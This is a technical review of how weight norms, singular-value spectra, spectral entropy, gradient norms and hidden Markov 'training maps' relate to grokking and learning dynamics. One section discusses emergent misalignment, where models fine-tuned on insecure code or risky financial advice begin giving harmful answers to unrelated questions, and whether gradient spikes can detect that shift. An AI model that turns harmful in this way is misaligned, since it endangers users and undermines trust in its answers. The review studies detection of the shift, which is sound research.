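A network can learn without its spectrum changing. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained the same two-layer network in four ways, with 1,000 inputs, 1,500 hidden units and 2,000 training examples. They call such networks "linear-width" because these three numbers are similar in size. The target outputs came from a formula that depended mainly on one direction in the input, plus some noise.

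| Training method | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training set at each step | 5 | Unchanged | 0.364 |
| Small batches | 0.1 | Unchanged | 0.369 |
| Small batches | 22 | Bulk plus one large value | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail of large values | 0.211 |

The first two networks still explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in unseen data. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on the whole data set can drive the training loss towards zero without changing the overall shape of the spectrum. In a wide layer, the L2 norm of the weight change needed to fit the data grows like the square root of the width, while that of the initial weights grows in proportion to the width. The change is therefore too small to alter most singular values, although the theorem does not rule out a few isolated large ones.

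To locate the change, the team trained the small-batch network at a range of learning rates, each time to a training loss below 0.00001. Only above a certain rate did a singular value leave the bulk, and the matching direction in the weights then also lined up with the direction that determined the training answers. Two networks with nearly the same training loss can thus have quite different spectra if they were trained at different learning rates.

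Adam did best in this comparison and produced many large singular values, but a heavy-tailed spectrum does not guarantee good performance. Another network in the paper had a heavy-tailed spectrum after training and an R² of −0.48, which is worse than always predicting the average. In a task with five relevant directions, Adam's advantage came with an alignment between those five and the directions with large singular values. Singular values alone cannot show this alignment, and checking for it requires knowing which directions are relevant.

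### Falling rank and widening gaps

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. Trained matrices seldom have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers use an effective rank, which is roughly the number of singular values large enough to matter. The effective rank can fall during training even if the spectral norm hardly changes.

Yunis and colleagues (2024) tracked singular values and their directions throughout training in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, now a chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). Their experiments covered small grokking tasks, image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. Across these tasks, the singular values grew unequally, so a few came to dominate and the effective rank fell.

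In the grokking experiments, rank fell as the networks began to generalise, and neither happened without enough weight decay. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, ended with a higher rank than networks trained on true ones. Rank therefore seems to give some indication of whether a network has found a rule. The link between rank and grokking is harder to interpret, because weight decay could lower the rank and cause generalisation independently.

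*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports the singular values of an attention matrix in a model trained on Dyck sequences, which are strings of correctly nested brackets. The three largest began almost equal, at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. In one run with weight decay, the largest was about 1.24 by step 20,000 and the second was below 0.001. The matrix had changed from stretching many directions about equally to stretching just one, yet its spectral norm was 11 per cent lower than at the start.

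When grokking occurred, however, the gap between the first two values was still small, and it kept growing long afterwards. The same happened on SCAN, a task that turns simple commands into sequences of actions. The preprint concludes that grokking caused the gap on these tasks. It contrasts this with modular arithmetic, where the gap is predicted to come before grokking.

In runs without weight decay, the gap stayed far smaller. Weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, and the gradient restores only those that help reduce the loss. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) also attributes the decline of the smaller singular values towards zero on both tasks to weight decay. Rank can therefore fall because weight decay is removing leftover random weights after the network has learned the rule.

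*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) adds a penalty that directly pushes matrices towards low rank. The penalty can make rank fall faster, especially when training data are scarce. But the preprint does not report results across several seeds. It also does not claim that falling rank causes generalisation, noting that rank falling first is not enough to show this.

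### Spectral entropy

Spectral entropy summarises how evenly a whole spectrum is spread. If p₁, …, p_d are the shares that each of d values contributes to their total, then

spectral entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d) / ln d

Spectral entropy is 1 if all the values are equal and 0 if only one is non-zero. For example, the values 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 0.5, and the values 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.68. Multiplying every value by the same positive number does not change the result.

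*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the norm-separation law, proposes spectral entropy as a warning signal for grokking. It applies the entropy formula to the network's activations, the numbers that its last hidden layer produces for a fixed set of 512 examples. The formula uses how much the activations vary along each of their main directions. DeMoss and colleagues (2024) instead computed the entropy of a weight matrix from its singular values and added it to the loss as a penalty, which led networks to grok.

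Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with ten seeds. Its average entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to 0.609 at grokking, which came at step 14,360 on average. In all ten runs, the entropy dropped by more than 0.05 within a short window before grokking, on average 1,020 steps ahead of it.

The paper also describes 0.609 as a critical threshold that every run crosses before it generalises. This is doubtful, because 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, and individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. If entropy only fell before grokking, as the paper describes, the run at 0.654 generalised before it reached the threshold. The sharp drop is better evidence of a leading signal, although on the task of composing permutations of five objects it came before grokking in only five of ten runs. The researchers attribute this to the task's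 short delays, which left little time for their detection window to work.

#### The norm-matched control

The team tested whether the fall in entropy matters by blending each example's activations with 10 per cent of another example's at every training step. Average grokking time rose from 14,360 steps to 19,420 (p = 0.044). They then repeated the experiment with 30 seeds while rescaling the weights so that the weight norm followed its usual course. Twenty-eight of these networks grokked, after an average of 22,664 steps.

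The control shows that a change in the total norm does not explain the delay, but it does not establish that entropy does. Blending randomly paired examples multiplies the variance in every direction by about 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²), and scaling every direction equally leaves spectral entropy unchanged. The blending must therefore have affected entropy indirectly, by changing what the network learned, and those changes could have delayed grokking without acting through entropy. The researchers mention altered gradients as a possible confounder and call their evidence interventional rather than fully causal.

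The paper also reports that blending kept the entropy from falling below 0.609. If so, a network can grok without its entropy crossing that value, since all ten networks in the first experiment eventually generalised.

#### The forecast

The forecasting formula is

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

The formula gives about 13,300 steps remaining at an entropy of 0.78 and about 4,700 at 0.70. In these runs, it accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the time remaining, while a similar fit using the weight norm accounted for only 7 per cent.

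The headline error of 4.1 per cent is for a forecast made at the last step before grokking, and it is a percentage of the whole run. In a run of average length, that forecast is still wrong by almost 600 steps. The 95 per cent range for a forecast is about 6,000 steps either way. The forecasts first came within 20 per cent of the right answer about 12,000 steps ahead, but all the runs used the same settings, so using the average grokking time of the other seeds as the forecast might have been nearly as accurate that early.

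Entropy can also fall without the network generalizing. When the team trained a network without attention on addition modulo 41, its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. They attribute the failure to the type of network, but similar networks can grok modular addition, as the team's two-layer networks did in the clamping experiments.

The activations had concentrated on a few directions in both networks, but those directions matched the waves that solve modular addition only in the transformer. As with heavy tails, concentration helps only if it is in the right directions. A measure of alignment with the waves can distinguish the two cases, which entropy cannot, but it requires knowing the solution in advance.

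### The power-law exponent and later loss of generalisation

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation summarises a spectrum by how quickly its large values thin out. The method squares a weight matrix's singular values and fits the largest ones with a power law:

number of values near x ∝ x^(−α)

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. Doubling x cuts the number of values above it to an eighth if α is 4, but only to a half if α is 2. According to the theory, training builds up strong correlations among the weights, which produce a heavy tail. Like spectral entropy, α stays the same if every weight doubles. The fitted α depends on the chosen starting point of the tail, and a small matrix provides few values to fit.

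Prakash and Martin (2025) used the exponent to study what happens long after grokking. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, they trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images for about 10 million steps. The network fitted its training data and then generalised, as in other grokking experiments. Much later, its test accuracy collapsed while its training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call anti-grokking.

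They report that α falls below 2 around this collapse, and that none of the other measures they tried, including the weight norm, distinguishes the collapse from successful grokking. A statistic that signals such a collapse without test data would be useful, but the evidence comes from one small network on one task. Most grokking experiments stop far too early to check the result. Truong and colleagues, for example, stopped at 50,000 steps, when their spectral entropy was still slowly falling.

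### Comparing finished models

Much of the evidence about norms and spectra comes from comparing finished networks. In *Predicting Trends in the Quality of State-of-the-Art Neural Networks Without Access to Training or Testing Data*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) examined hundreds of published models. Average norms correlated well with reported test accuracy among well-trained models, but often failed to distinguish these models from poorly trained ones. Measures based on power-law fits did better at both tasks.

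One of their examples compares GPT with GPT-2, a later language model trained on much more text. GPT had smaller norms, so a rule that favours small norms would rate it higher. But its power-law exponents were larger, which correctly indicated that it was less well trained.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a more controlled comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, systematically varying settings such as width, depth, batch size and learning rate. They then tested how well over 40 measures ranked the networks by the gap between training and test performance. Many norm-based measures did poorly, and some ranked the networks backwards. For example, a measure based on the product of the layers' spectral norms was larger in networks that generalised better.

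This result is evidence against treating a small norm as a sign of good generalisation when comparing networks that differ in design or training. It is much weaker evidence about whether a norm can track progress within one run. Width, depth and learning rate all affect norms and differ between the compared networks, whereas a single run usually keeps the network and most settings fixed. A norm could be a poor way to rank finished models and still change at a consistent point before each of them generalises.

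The power-law exponent may identify the better of two published models, but that comparison does not show when the exponent reached its final value. It could have done so before the network generalised, at the same time, or long afterwards, as the gap between singular values did on the Dyck task.

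## What gradient magnitudes show and what else moves them

The gradient norm can change much faster than weight norms or singular values because it reflects what training is doing now, while they reflect everything it has done so far. Engineers already log the gradient norm in most large training runs to check stability, and a sudden rise looks like a sign that the network is learning something new.

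### Plateaus and sudden drops

For ordinary gradient descent with small steps and no weight decay, the gradient norm is closely tied to the slope of the loss curve:

fall in loss per step ≈ η × (gradient norm)²

Here η is the learning rate, and the gradient is the average over all the training data. With a learning rate of 0.01, a loss that falls by only 0.01 over 10,000 steps implies a gradient norm of about 0.01. If the loss then falls by 1 in 100 steps, the norm must be about 1, a hundred times larger than on the plateau. This spike comes at the same time as the drop and adds little to what the loss curve already shows.

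Gradient magnitude is less closely tied to changes in the loss when weight decay is active. During a grokking plateau, gradient updates may do little more than restore what weight decay removes, so the loss stays flat although the gradient is not zero. For example, under ordinary gradient descent with a weight decay of 0.01, if the updates exactly offset the decay in a network with a weight norm of 50, the gradient norm is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

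The gradient's direction can also carry information that its magnitude does not. In sparse parity, for example, the gradient's largest entries correspond to the hidden bits long before the loss falls.

### Signal and sampling noise

The gradient of a batch differs by chance from the full gradient, the one over all the training data. For randomly drawn examples, signal and noise combine as follows:

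average squared norm of a batch gradient = S² + N²/B

S, the signal, is the norm of the full gradient. N is the typical distance between one example's gradient and the full gradient, and B is the batch size. The table shows how the measured norm changes when N is 100 and S doubles from 1 to 2.

| Batch size | Norm when S = 1 | Norm when S = 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.20 | 1.5% |
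| 10,000 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.005 | 2.002 | 99% |

With batches of 100, the doubling would be almost invisible. One can estimate the signal by taking the dot product of the gradients from two independent batches at the same checkpoint. The noise in the two batches is unrelated, so on average the dot product equals S². When noise dominates, a reliable estimate requires many such pairs.

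Noise also affects how well some optimisers work. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models to compare 11 optimisers. In language models with 124 million parameters, methods that use only the sign of each entry, such as Signum and Lion, benefited greatly when the batch grew from 16,000 to 131,000 tokens. The researchers explain that taking signs makes an optimiser sensitive to gradient noise. If the noise in an entry outweighs its signal, the sign is wrong almost half the time.

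Gradients can stay noisy even after a network has learned all it can. Suppose a model predicts a fair coin toss and has correctly learned to give heads a probability of 0.5. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for its single logit is 0.5 after a tail and −0.5 after a head. The expected gradient is zero, so the loss is at its minimum, but each toss still produces a gradient of magnitude 0.5. Averaged over a batch of 100 tosses, the gradient typically has a magnitude of about 0.05.

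Predicting the next word of a text resembles the coin toss, because many continuations are possible. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, contrasts this with older test problems such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, where networks train on the same images many times and few labels are wrong. On these problems, the gradient of every example can shrink towards zero. Large language models often train on each piece of text only once, and their gradient norm depends mainly on noise and on the scale set by normalisation layers, so a small gradient is not expected even near a minimum.

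### How weight decay sets the gradient norm

A normalisation layer cancels any rescaling of the weights just before it, so rescaling them does not change the loss. The gradient is therefore at right angles to those weights.

If doubling all the weights leaves a network's function unchanged, it halves their gradient, because a change of 0.1 in a weight then matters half as much. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and have gradient norms that differ by any factor.

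Defazio builds on an analysis by Van Laarhoven (2017) to work out how weight decay and the gradient balance in such a layer. Let W be the layer's weight norm and G its gradient norm. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay, and then adds a step of length ηG at right angles to them. By Pythagoras's theorem,

new W² = (1 − ηλ)² × W² + η² × G²

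At equilibrium, the new W equals the old one. Expanding the square and dropping the tiny term η²λ² leaves

2ηλ × W² ≈ η² × G², so G/W ≈ √(2λ/η)

Neither the loss nor the task appears in the final ratio. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and the sideways steps make them grow. Weights smaller than the size at which these effects balance have large gradients, which make them grow, while larger weights have small gradients, so weight decay shrinks them.

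With a weight decay of 0.0001, the target ratio depends on the learning rate as follows. The last column gives the time weight decay alone would take to halve the weights.

| Learning rate | Target ratio of gradient norm to weight norm | Steps to halve the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 69,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 690,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.45 | 6.9 million |

Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the target ratio tenfold, but it also makes the weights adjust a hundred times more slowly, so the actual ratio lags behind the target late in training.

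Defazio tested the prediction on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. At a constant learning rate, the layers' ratios started out different but soon converged on the predicted ratio and stayed there. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly towards zero, the predicted ratio rose during training, and the layers' ratios tracked it for most of the run. Near the end, the predicted and actual ratios both rose rapidly, but the actual ratios lagged behind.

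### The rise at the end of a language-model run

The same effect appeared when Defazio trained a language model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, using AdamW and a cosine schedule. The gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training. A falling learning rate is enough to produce this increase, which could be mistaken on a plot for the start of an abrupt change.

The proposed correction, AdamC, lowers weight decay in step with the learning rate:

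corrected weight decay = λ × current learning rate / highest learning rate

The current learning rate then cancels out of the target ratio, which stays at √(2λ/highest learning rate). In the language model, the correction largely removed the rise in the gradient norm, kept the weight norm much steadier and lowered the loss. A corresponding change to SGD in ResNet-50, averaged over five seeds, removed the sharp rise at the end but left a slow upward drift that the theory does not explain.

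Defazio notes that a run of 10 billion tokens, a common length for testing optimisers, is too short to show the rise in gradient norm. A rough calculation supports this. AdamW's updates have a roughly constant size, so the squared weight norm of a normalised layer tends towards a level proportional to the learning rate. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly from 0.001, the lowest starting value Defazio tried, to zero, with the run's weight decay of 0.05 and 256,000 tokens per step. The gradient norm of a layer that starts at equilibrium then ends at about 2.7 times its initial value after 200 billion tokens, but only 1.3 times after 10 billion. The calculation assumes that what the network can do does not change.

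The final learning rate also affects gradient magnitudes. Semenov and colleagues lowered theirs to 1 per cent of its peak, rather than the more common 10 per cent. With ordinary weight decay, the target ratio then rises tenfold instead of about threefold, so two teams training the same model with different final learning rates could see quite different gradient curves.

The learning-rate schedule also affects maxima. A looser version of the argument, applied to AdamW, suggests that the largest weight in a normalised layer settles near √(η/2λ). With a weight decay of 0.05, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 would eventually shrink this maximum from 0.1 to 0.01.

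### A dispute over the explanation

Defazio's language model used the Llama 3 design, in which most layers do not feed directly into a normalisation layer. Defazio acknowledges this and still applied the correction to every layer except the output. The correction worked, although the derivation does not strictly cover layers that don't feed directly into normalisation.

In *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, Chou (2025) doubts that right angles are the reason. Chou trained an image-classifying transformer on ImageNet with a version of AdamW that cancels any weight growth caused by the part of each update perpendicular to the weights. In Defazio's derivation, only this growth offsets weight decay, so the weights should have shrunk steadily. Instead, the weight norm and gradient norm followed almost the same curves as with ordinary AdamW, and accuracy was 77.15 per cent, compared with 77.45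 per cent for ordinary AdamW.

Momentum may explain this result. An optimiser with momentum steps along a running average of recent gradients, so each update partly repeats earlier ones. Those earlier updates are already part of the weights, so repeating them pushes the weights further along their own direction. Chou's formula for Scion, another optimiser with momentum, implies that if each new gradient makes up a tenth of the average, the sideways part supplies only about a nineteenth of the growth. If AdamW behaves similarly, cancelling that part would lower the weight norm by only about 3 per cent. The experiment would then be evidence against a derivation that leaves out momentum, but not against the balance between updates and weight decay.

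The two accounts lead to the same correction to weight decay, although Chou assumes only that updates eventually become unrelated to the current weights. Under either account, lowering the learning rate in ordinary AdamW lowers the weight norm and can raise the gradient norm.

### Rising gradients at a constant learning rate

The gradient norm can also drift upwards when the learning rate never falls. *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) studies a method that keeps the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and uses the average of all the weights so far as the final model. The method computes gradients at a point made up mostly of this average.

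At a constant learning rate, weight decay keeps the norm of the latest weights roughly constant, so they stay near the surface of a sphere. The average of different points on a sphere lies inside it, so the averaged weights have a smaller norm. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.71. In one experiment, the norm of the averaged weights fell by roughly half before levelling off. Halving the weights before a normalisation layer doubles their gradient.

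With a weight decay of 0.05, the gradient norm more than doubled during training. It was much steadier with a weight decay of 0.002, because the weights grew and offset the effect of averaging. After warm-up, the gradient norm changed by only 25 per cent under AdamW with a linear schedule, and hardly at all under AdamC.

This kind of rise distorts the plot and also changes how fast the network learns. Under SGD, a normalised layer's effective learning rate is proportional to η/W², and so to η × G². If the gradient norm doubles because the weights have shrunk, the effective learning rate quadruples. Defazio compensated by dividing the step size by the L1 norm of the gradient, smoothed over recent steps. The final loss matched the best earlier result, and the weight norm stayed stable.

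### The signal-to-noise dispute

Older work by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, compared each layer's average gradient (the signal) with its variation between batches (the noise) instead of measuring the total norm. Early in training the average was larger, so successive steps pointed in much the same direction. Later the variation was larger, and the weights moved more like a random walk. They named these phases drift and diffusion.

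They also estimated how much information each layer carried about the input and about the label. In their networks, the layers first gained information about the label and then lost information about the input, a loss they called compression. They proposed that the random motion of the diffusion phase caused compression, and that compression helped the network generalise. If so, a fall in the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio would mark the start of compression.

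Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, showed that the change in the gradient and the compression can occur separately. Networks that replace negative values with zero showed the same gradient change but did not compress. Networks with the activation function tanh compressed even when every step used the whole training set, which leaves no sampling noise. They traced this compression to tanh itself, which turns all large inputs into outputs close to 1 or −1, making different inputs hard to tell apart. Networks without compression could still generalise well.

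The change in the gradient has a simpler explanation. As a network fits its data, the average gradient (the signal) shrinks because less error remains to correct, while the gradients of individual examples continue to differ from one another (the noise). In most training runs, the noise therefore exceeds the signal at some point, whatever happens inside the layers.

*Opening the Black Box* is one of many attempts to divide training into phases using gradients. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes another, which uses the largest eigenvalue of the gradient's covariance matrix. This eigenvalue measures how much gradients vary along the direction where they vary most. It rises steadily early in training and then oscillates.

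### A gradient spike during fine-tuning

The most promising case for the gradient norm comes from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, fine-tuned only to write insecure code, began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect on a small scale in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* to study when it appears.

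Their version keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains an adapter, a small addition to a weight matrix. A rank-1 adapter consists of two vectors and has the same form as a single learned direction, s × u × vᵀ, so researchers can track both its direction and its size throughout training.

To find turns, they compare the adapter vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

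turn at step t = cosine similarity of (v₍t+5₎ − v₍t₎) and (v₍t−5₎ − v₍t₎)

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the result is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1. The measure ignores how far the vector has moved, so it can detect a turn that leaves the norm unchanged.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a finding by Turner and colleagues. They describe the original finding as a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, with a clear spike in the gradient norm and a turn in the adapter that matched the change in behaviour. If so, the gradient norm would at least signal a dangerous change as it happens.

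Rao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They used both a rank-1 and a rank-32 adapter. About every 25 steps in each phase, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and another language model judged whether the answers were misaligned.

The model became misaligned, but neither the gradient norm nor the direction of the rank-1 adapter showed when. Apart from jumps where the training data changed, the gradient norm had only one clear spike, near step 200, which Rao and colleagues call spurious. The adapter's direction also changed sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but this did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, the direction measure oscillated regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

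The replication also has weaknesses. Its gradient plot comes from the rank-32 adapter, and the researchers compare the turn in the rank-1 adapter with the behaviour of the rank-32 model. They also trained only on financial advice. A failure under these conditions shows that the signal is fragile, but not that the original spike was an accident.

Rao and colleagues also found a lower gradient norm during training on safe advice than on risky advice, and suggest that the model may resist misalignment. Answer length could be part of the reason, because the safe answers were originally much longer and averaging the loss over more tokens reduces the noise in the gradient. Earlier, the model had seemed to recover from misalignment after only 40 safe examples and then stay aligned, but most of this apparent resilience disappeared when the team matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers.

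### When behaviour changes

A real gradient spike may still come too early to date the change in behaviour. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), a speculative paper that compares learning with chemistry, cites Arnold and Lörch (2025) for the finding that behaviour changes well after the gradient norm peaks. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that, in the same study, alignment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total change in the model's behaviour and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona.

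These figures suggest a reason for the delay. The gradient norm combines all the changes the training data is making to the model. If nearly all of them concern style or the narrow task, the peak will probably show when the model learns those.

Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments also support this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and tested the open models at checkpoints throughout runs of about 40 steps. In the seven runs that led to misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned at least 93 per cent by step 8 with both seeds, and its alignment deteriorated only afterwards.

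The order is less clear for other data. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it every two steps. With misleading medical data, malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16, within the first 4 per cent of training, and invented facts had begun to increase earlier. With flawed mathematical data, malicious behaviour began at steps 160 to 186 and stayed near zero. Schreiber and Goldstein also found misalignment harder to separate from the task when they trained on medical data.

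A gradient spike could therefore come before, during or after the change in behaviour, depending on the data. Testing the model's answers was a more direct guide in these experiments. In the medical runs, invented facts were an early warning sign, appearing 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour. This result comes from one model, and the researchers did not test whether stopping at the warning sign would have prevented the malicious behaviour.

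### Update norms in individual components

Researchers can also measure each part of a network separately. One small, informal experiment did this for induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head helps the model predict "B". These heads tend to form within a short period of training and need at least two attention layers.

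The experiment used saved checkpoints of models with one, two and three attention layers. For each attention head, it measured the squared change in the weights between successive checkpoints, divided by the number of weights. This update norm is a proxy for the gradient.

In the deeper models, the heads that became induction heads were among those that changed most, but other heads sometimes changed as much. One head in the one-layer model changed far more, although that model cannot form induction heads in the usual way. The curve of total change also turned at about the same time in all three models. Without the one-layer model for comparison, the turn would have looked like a sign that induction heads were forming. Later, near 5 billion tokens, the update norms varied even more, probably because the learning rate changed.

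The checkpoints were also unevenly spaced, which makes the differences between them hard to compare. If one gap is four times as long as another, random movement makes the squared change about 4 times as large, while steady movement makes it 16 times as large. Dividing the squared change by the number of steps corrects for random movement but not for steady movement.

A companion experiment logged gradient norms in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs. The norms fell steeply at first, slightly sooner in the early layers, then rose again in the normalisation layers but kept falling in the final layer. Repeated runs gave similar curves, but none of these rises or falls matched a known change in what the network could do.

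## Reading many weight statistics together with a hidden Markov model

Every statistic described so far can miss a real change or move for reasons unrelated to learning. Hu and colleagues therefore follow fourteen at once. They train the same network many times with different seeds and fit one hidden Markov model to all the runs. The model divides training into a few stages, and a diagram shows the routes the runs took through them. If fast and slow runs took different routes, the diagram shows where they separated and which statistics differed there.

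### From checkpoints to a map of training

The statistical model, a hidden Markov model, assumes that a sequence of measurements comes from a system that moves between a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical measurements, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. For example, someone who saw only a household's daily electricity use might infer three states: ordinary days, cold days and holidays away.

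Hu and colleagues apply this to training as follows:

1. Train the network with 40 seeds and save checkpoints throughout.
2. Compute the fourteen statistics at every checkpoint, leaving out normalisation layers and embeddings (the matrices that turn each input symbol into a vector).
3. Standardise each statistic within each run by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that large numbers do not dominate small ones.
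4. Fit hidden Markov models with different numbers of states to 80 per cent of the runs, and use the other 20 per cent to choose between them.
5. Assign every checkpoint to a state.
6. Draw the states as points, with an arrow for each move that occurred in at least one run.

They call the diagram a training map. Each arrow is labeled with the three statistics that most influence the assignment to the new state, and with the difference in each statistic's average between the two states.

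The fourteen statistics fall into three groups.

| What they describe | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Spread of the weights | L1 norm, L2 norm, L1/L2, mean, median, variance |
| Spread of the biases | Mean, median, variance |
| What a layer does to its input | Spectral norm, mean and variance of the singular values, trace, trace divided by spectral norm |

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is a doubtful guide to what a layer does, because renumbering the neurons changes the trace without changing the network's output.

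The formula that Hu and colleagues print for the L2 norm is a misprint that gives the L1 norm, but they do not seem to have used it in their calculations. In one transition the L2 norm rises by 0.74 standard deviations and the L1 norm by 0.63, and these figures would be equal if both had been calculated with the L1 formula.

More states always fit the training data at least as well, so step 4 needs a penalty for complexity. Hu and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

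BIC = p × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here p is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the model accounts for the data. The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. With 10,000 checkpoints, each extra parameter adds 9.2 to the BIC, so it must raise ln(L) by more than 4.6 to lower the BIC overall. A state that describes fourteen statistics needs 14 averages and 105 variances and covariances, so the parameters for one more state add more than 1,000 to the BIC.

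The Baum–Welch algorithm fits the model by alternately estimating how likely each checkpoint is to belong to each state and updating the states' averages, covariances and transition probabilities to match. The result can depend on the starting values. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), who study these models as models of language, describe the fitting problem as full of poor local optima and say that it gets harder as the number of states grows. A map with six states is small by their standards, but refitting it from several starting points is still worthwhile to see whether the same routes appear. The Python library hmmlearn lets users set the starting values.

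### Forked maps and straight ones

Hu and colleagues repeated Nanda and colleagues' modular addition experiment with 40 seeds, and some runs generalised thousands of epochs before others. Every run began in state 1 of the hidden Markov model, where it memorised the training data, and reached a low loss on unseen data in state 3. The fastest runs went straight from state 1 to state 3. Slower runs passed through state 2 first, and those on the slowest of the three featured routes passed through state 5 and then state 2.

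The L2 norm was among the most influential statistics for these transitions. It was 1.68 standard deviations lower in state 3 than in state 1, compared with 0.59 lower in state 2 and 2.08 lower in state 5. Hu and colleagues conclude that generalisation is quickest when the norm drops by a "just-right" amount immediately after memorisation. They connect this with the Goldilocks zone in *Omnigrok*.

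This is less striking because each state has a single average norm, so the three figures are positions on one scale. Any run that reaches state 3 ends up about 1.68 below state 1, whichever route it takes. A direct run has the "right" drop because it goes straight to the final state. The map also describes the slower runs. Some stayed longer at a higher norm, while others seem to have fallen too far and come back up.

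The results for sparse parity were similar. Fast runs moved directly from the first state to one with a lower L2 norm, while slow runs first visited a state with a higher L2 norm.

All 40 runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 passed through the same five states in the same order, and the L1 and L2 norms rose at every transition. The 40 runs on MNIST also followed a single path, and their statistics mostly kept rising. Norms therefore rose during ordinary learning on these image classification tasks, whereas on modular addition and parity they fell as weight decay removed parts of the network that were no longer needed.

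These differences came from the training set-up as much as from the task. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation to the modular addition network and cut the batch size from 2,048 to 256, it learned about 30 times faster. The forks disappeared, leaving a straight map with three states. When they instead removed normalisation and residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output) from ResNet-18, its map forked at the first state. Runs on the fast branch took 3,530 steps on average to reach 40 per cent accuracy, and runs on the slow branch took 7,260. Each experiment changed two things at once, so neither isolates the effect of normalisation.

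To relate the routes to speed, Hu and colleagues calculated the share of each run's checkpoints in each state and used these shares in a linear regression to explain when the network converged. They defined convergence as the point when accuracy on unseen data first crossed a set threshold. The table gives the R² for each task and the number of states that BIC selected for the full model and for a model given only the L2 norm.

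| Task | Map | R² | States, all 14 statistics | States, L2 norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Forked | 0.977 | 6 | 15 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | Straight | 0.514 | 3 | 5 |
| Sparse parity | Forked | 0.961 | 6 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | Straight | 0.094 | 5 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | Forked | 0.905 | 5 | 15 |
| MNIST | Straight | 0.049 | 6 | 11 |

The two lowest R² values are no better than chance. With 40 runs and five or six states, unrelated numbers would give an average R² of about 0.10 to 0.13. Low values are expected when runs follow the same route at nearly the same pace, because there is little variation to explain, so they do not mean that the weight statistics failed to reflect learning.

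Hu and colleagues prefer the full model to the L2-only version because a map with six states is easier to interpret than one with fifteen. But the paper gives no R² for the L2-only model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the other thirteen statistics add information about timing. BIC's penalty per state is also much smaller for the L2-only model, because each state needs only 2 parameters (one average and one variance) instead of 119. Selecting by BIC therefore allows many more states.

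### Detour states

Hu and colleagues define a detour state as one that some runs converge without visiting and that has a positive regression coefficient, meaning that more time in the state is associated with later convergence. States 2 and 5 are detours in modular addition. Sparse parity and the destabilised ResNet each have one detour state, and the straight maps have none because every run visits every state.

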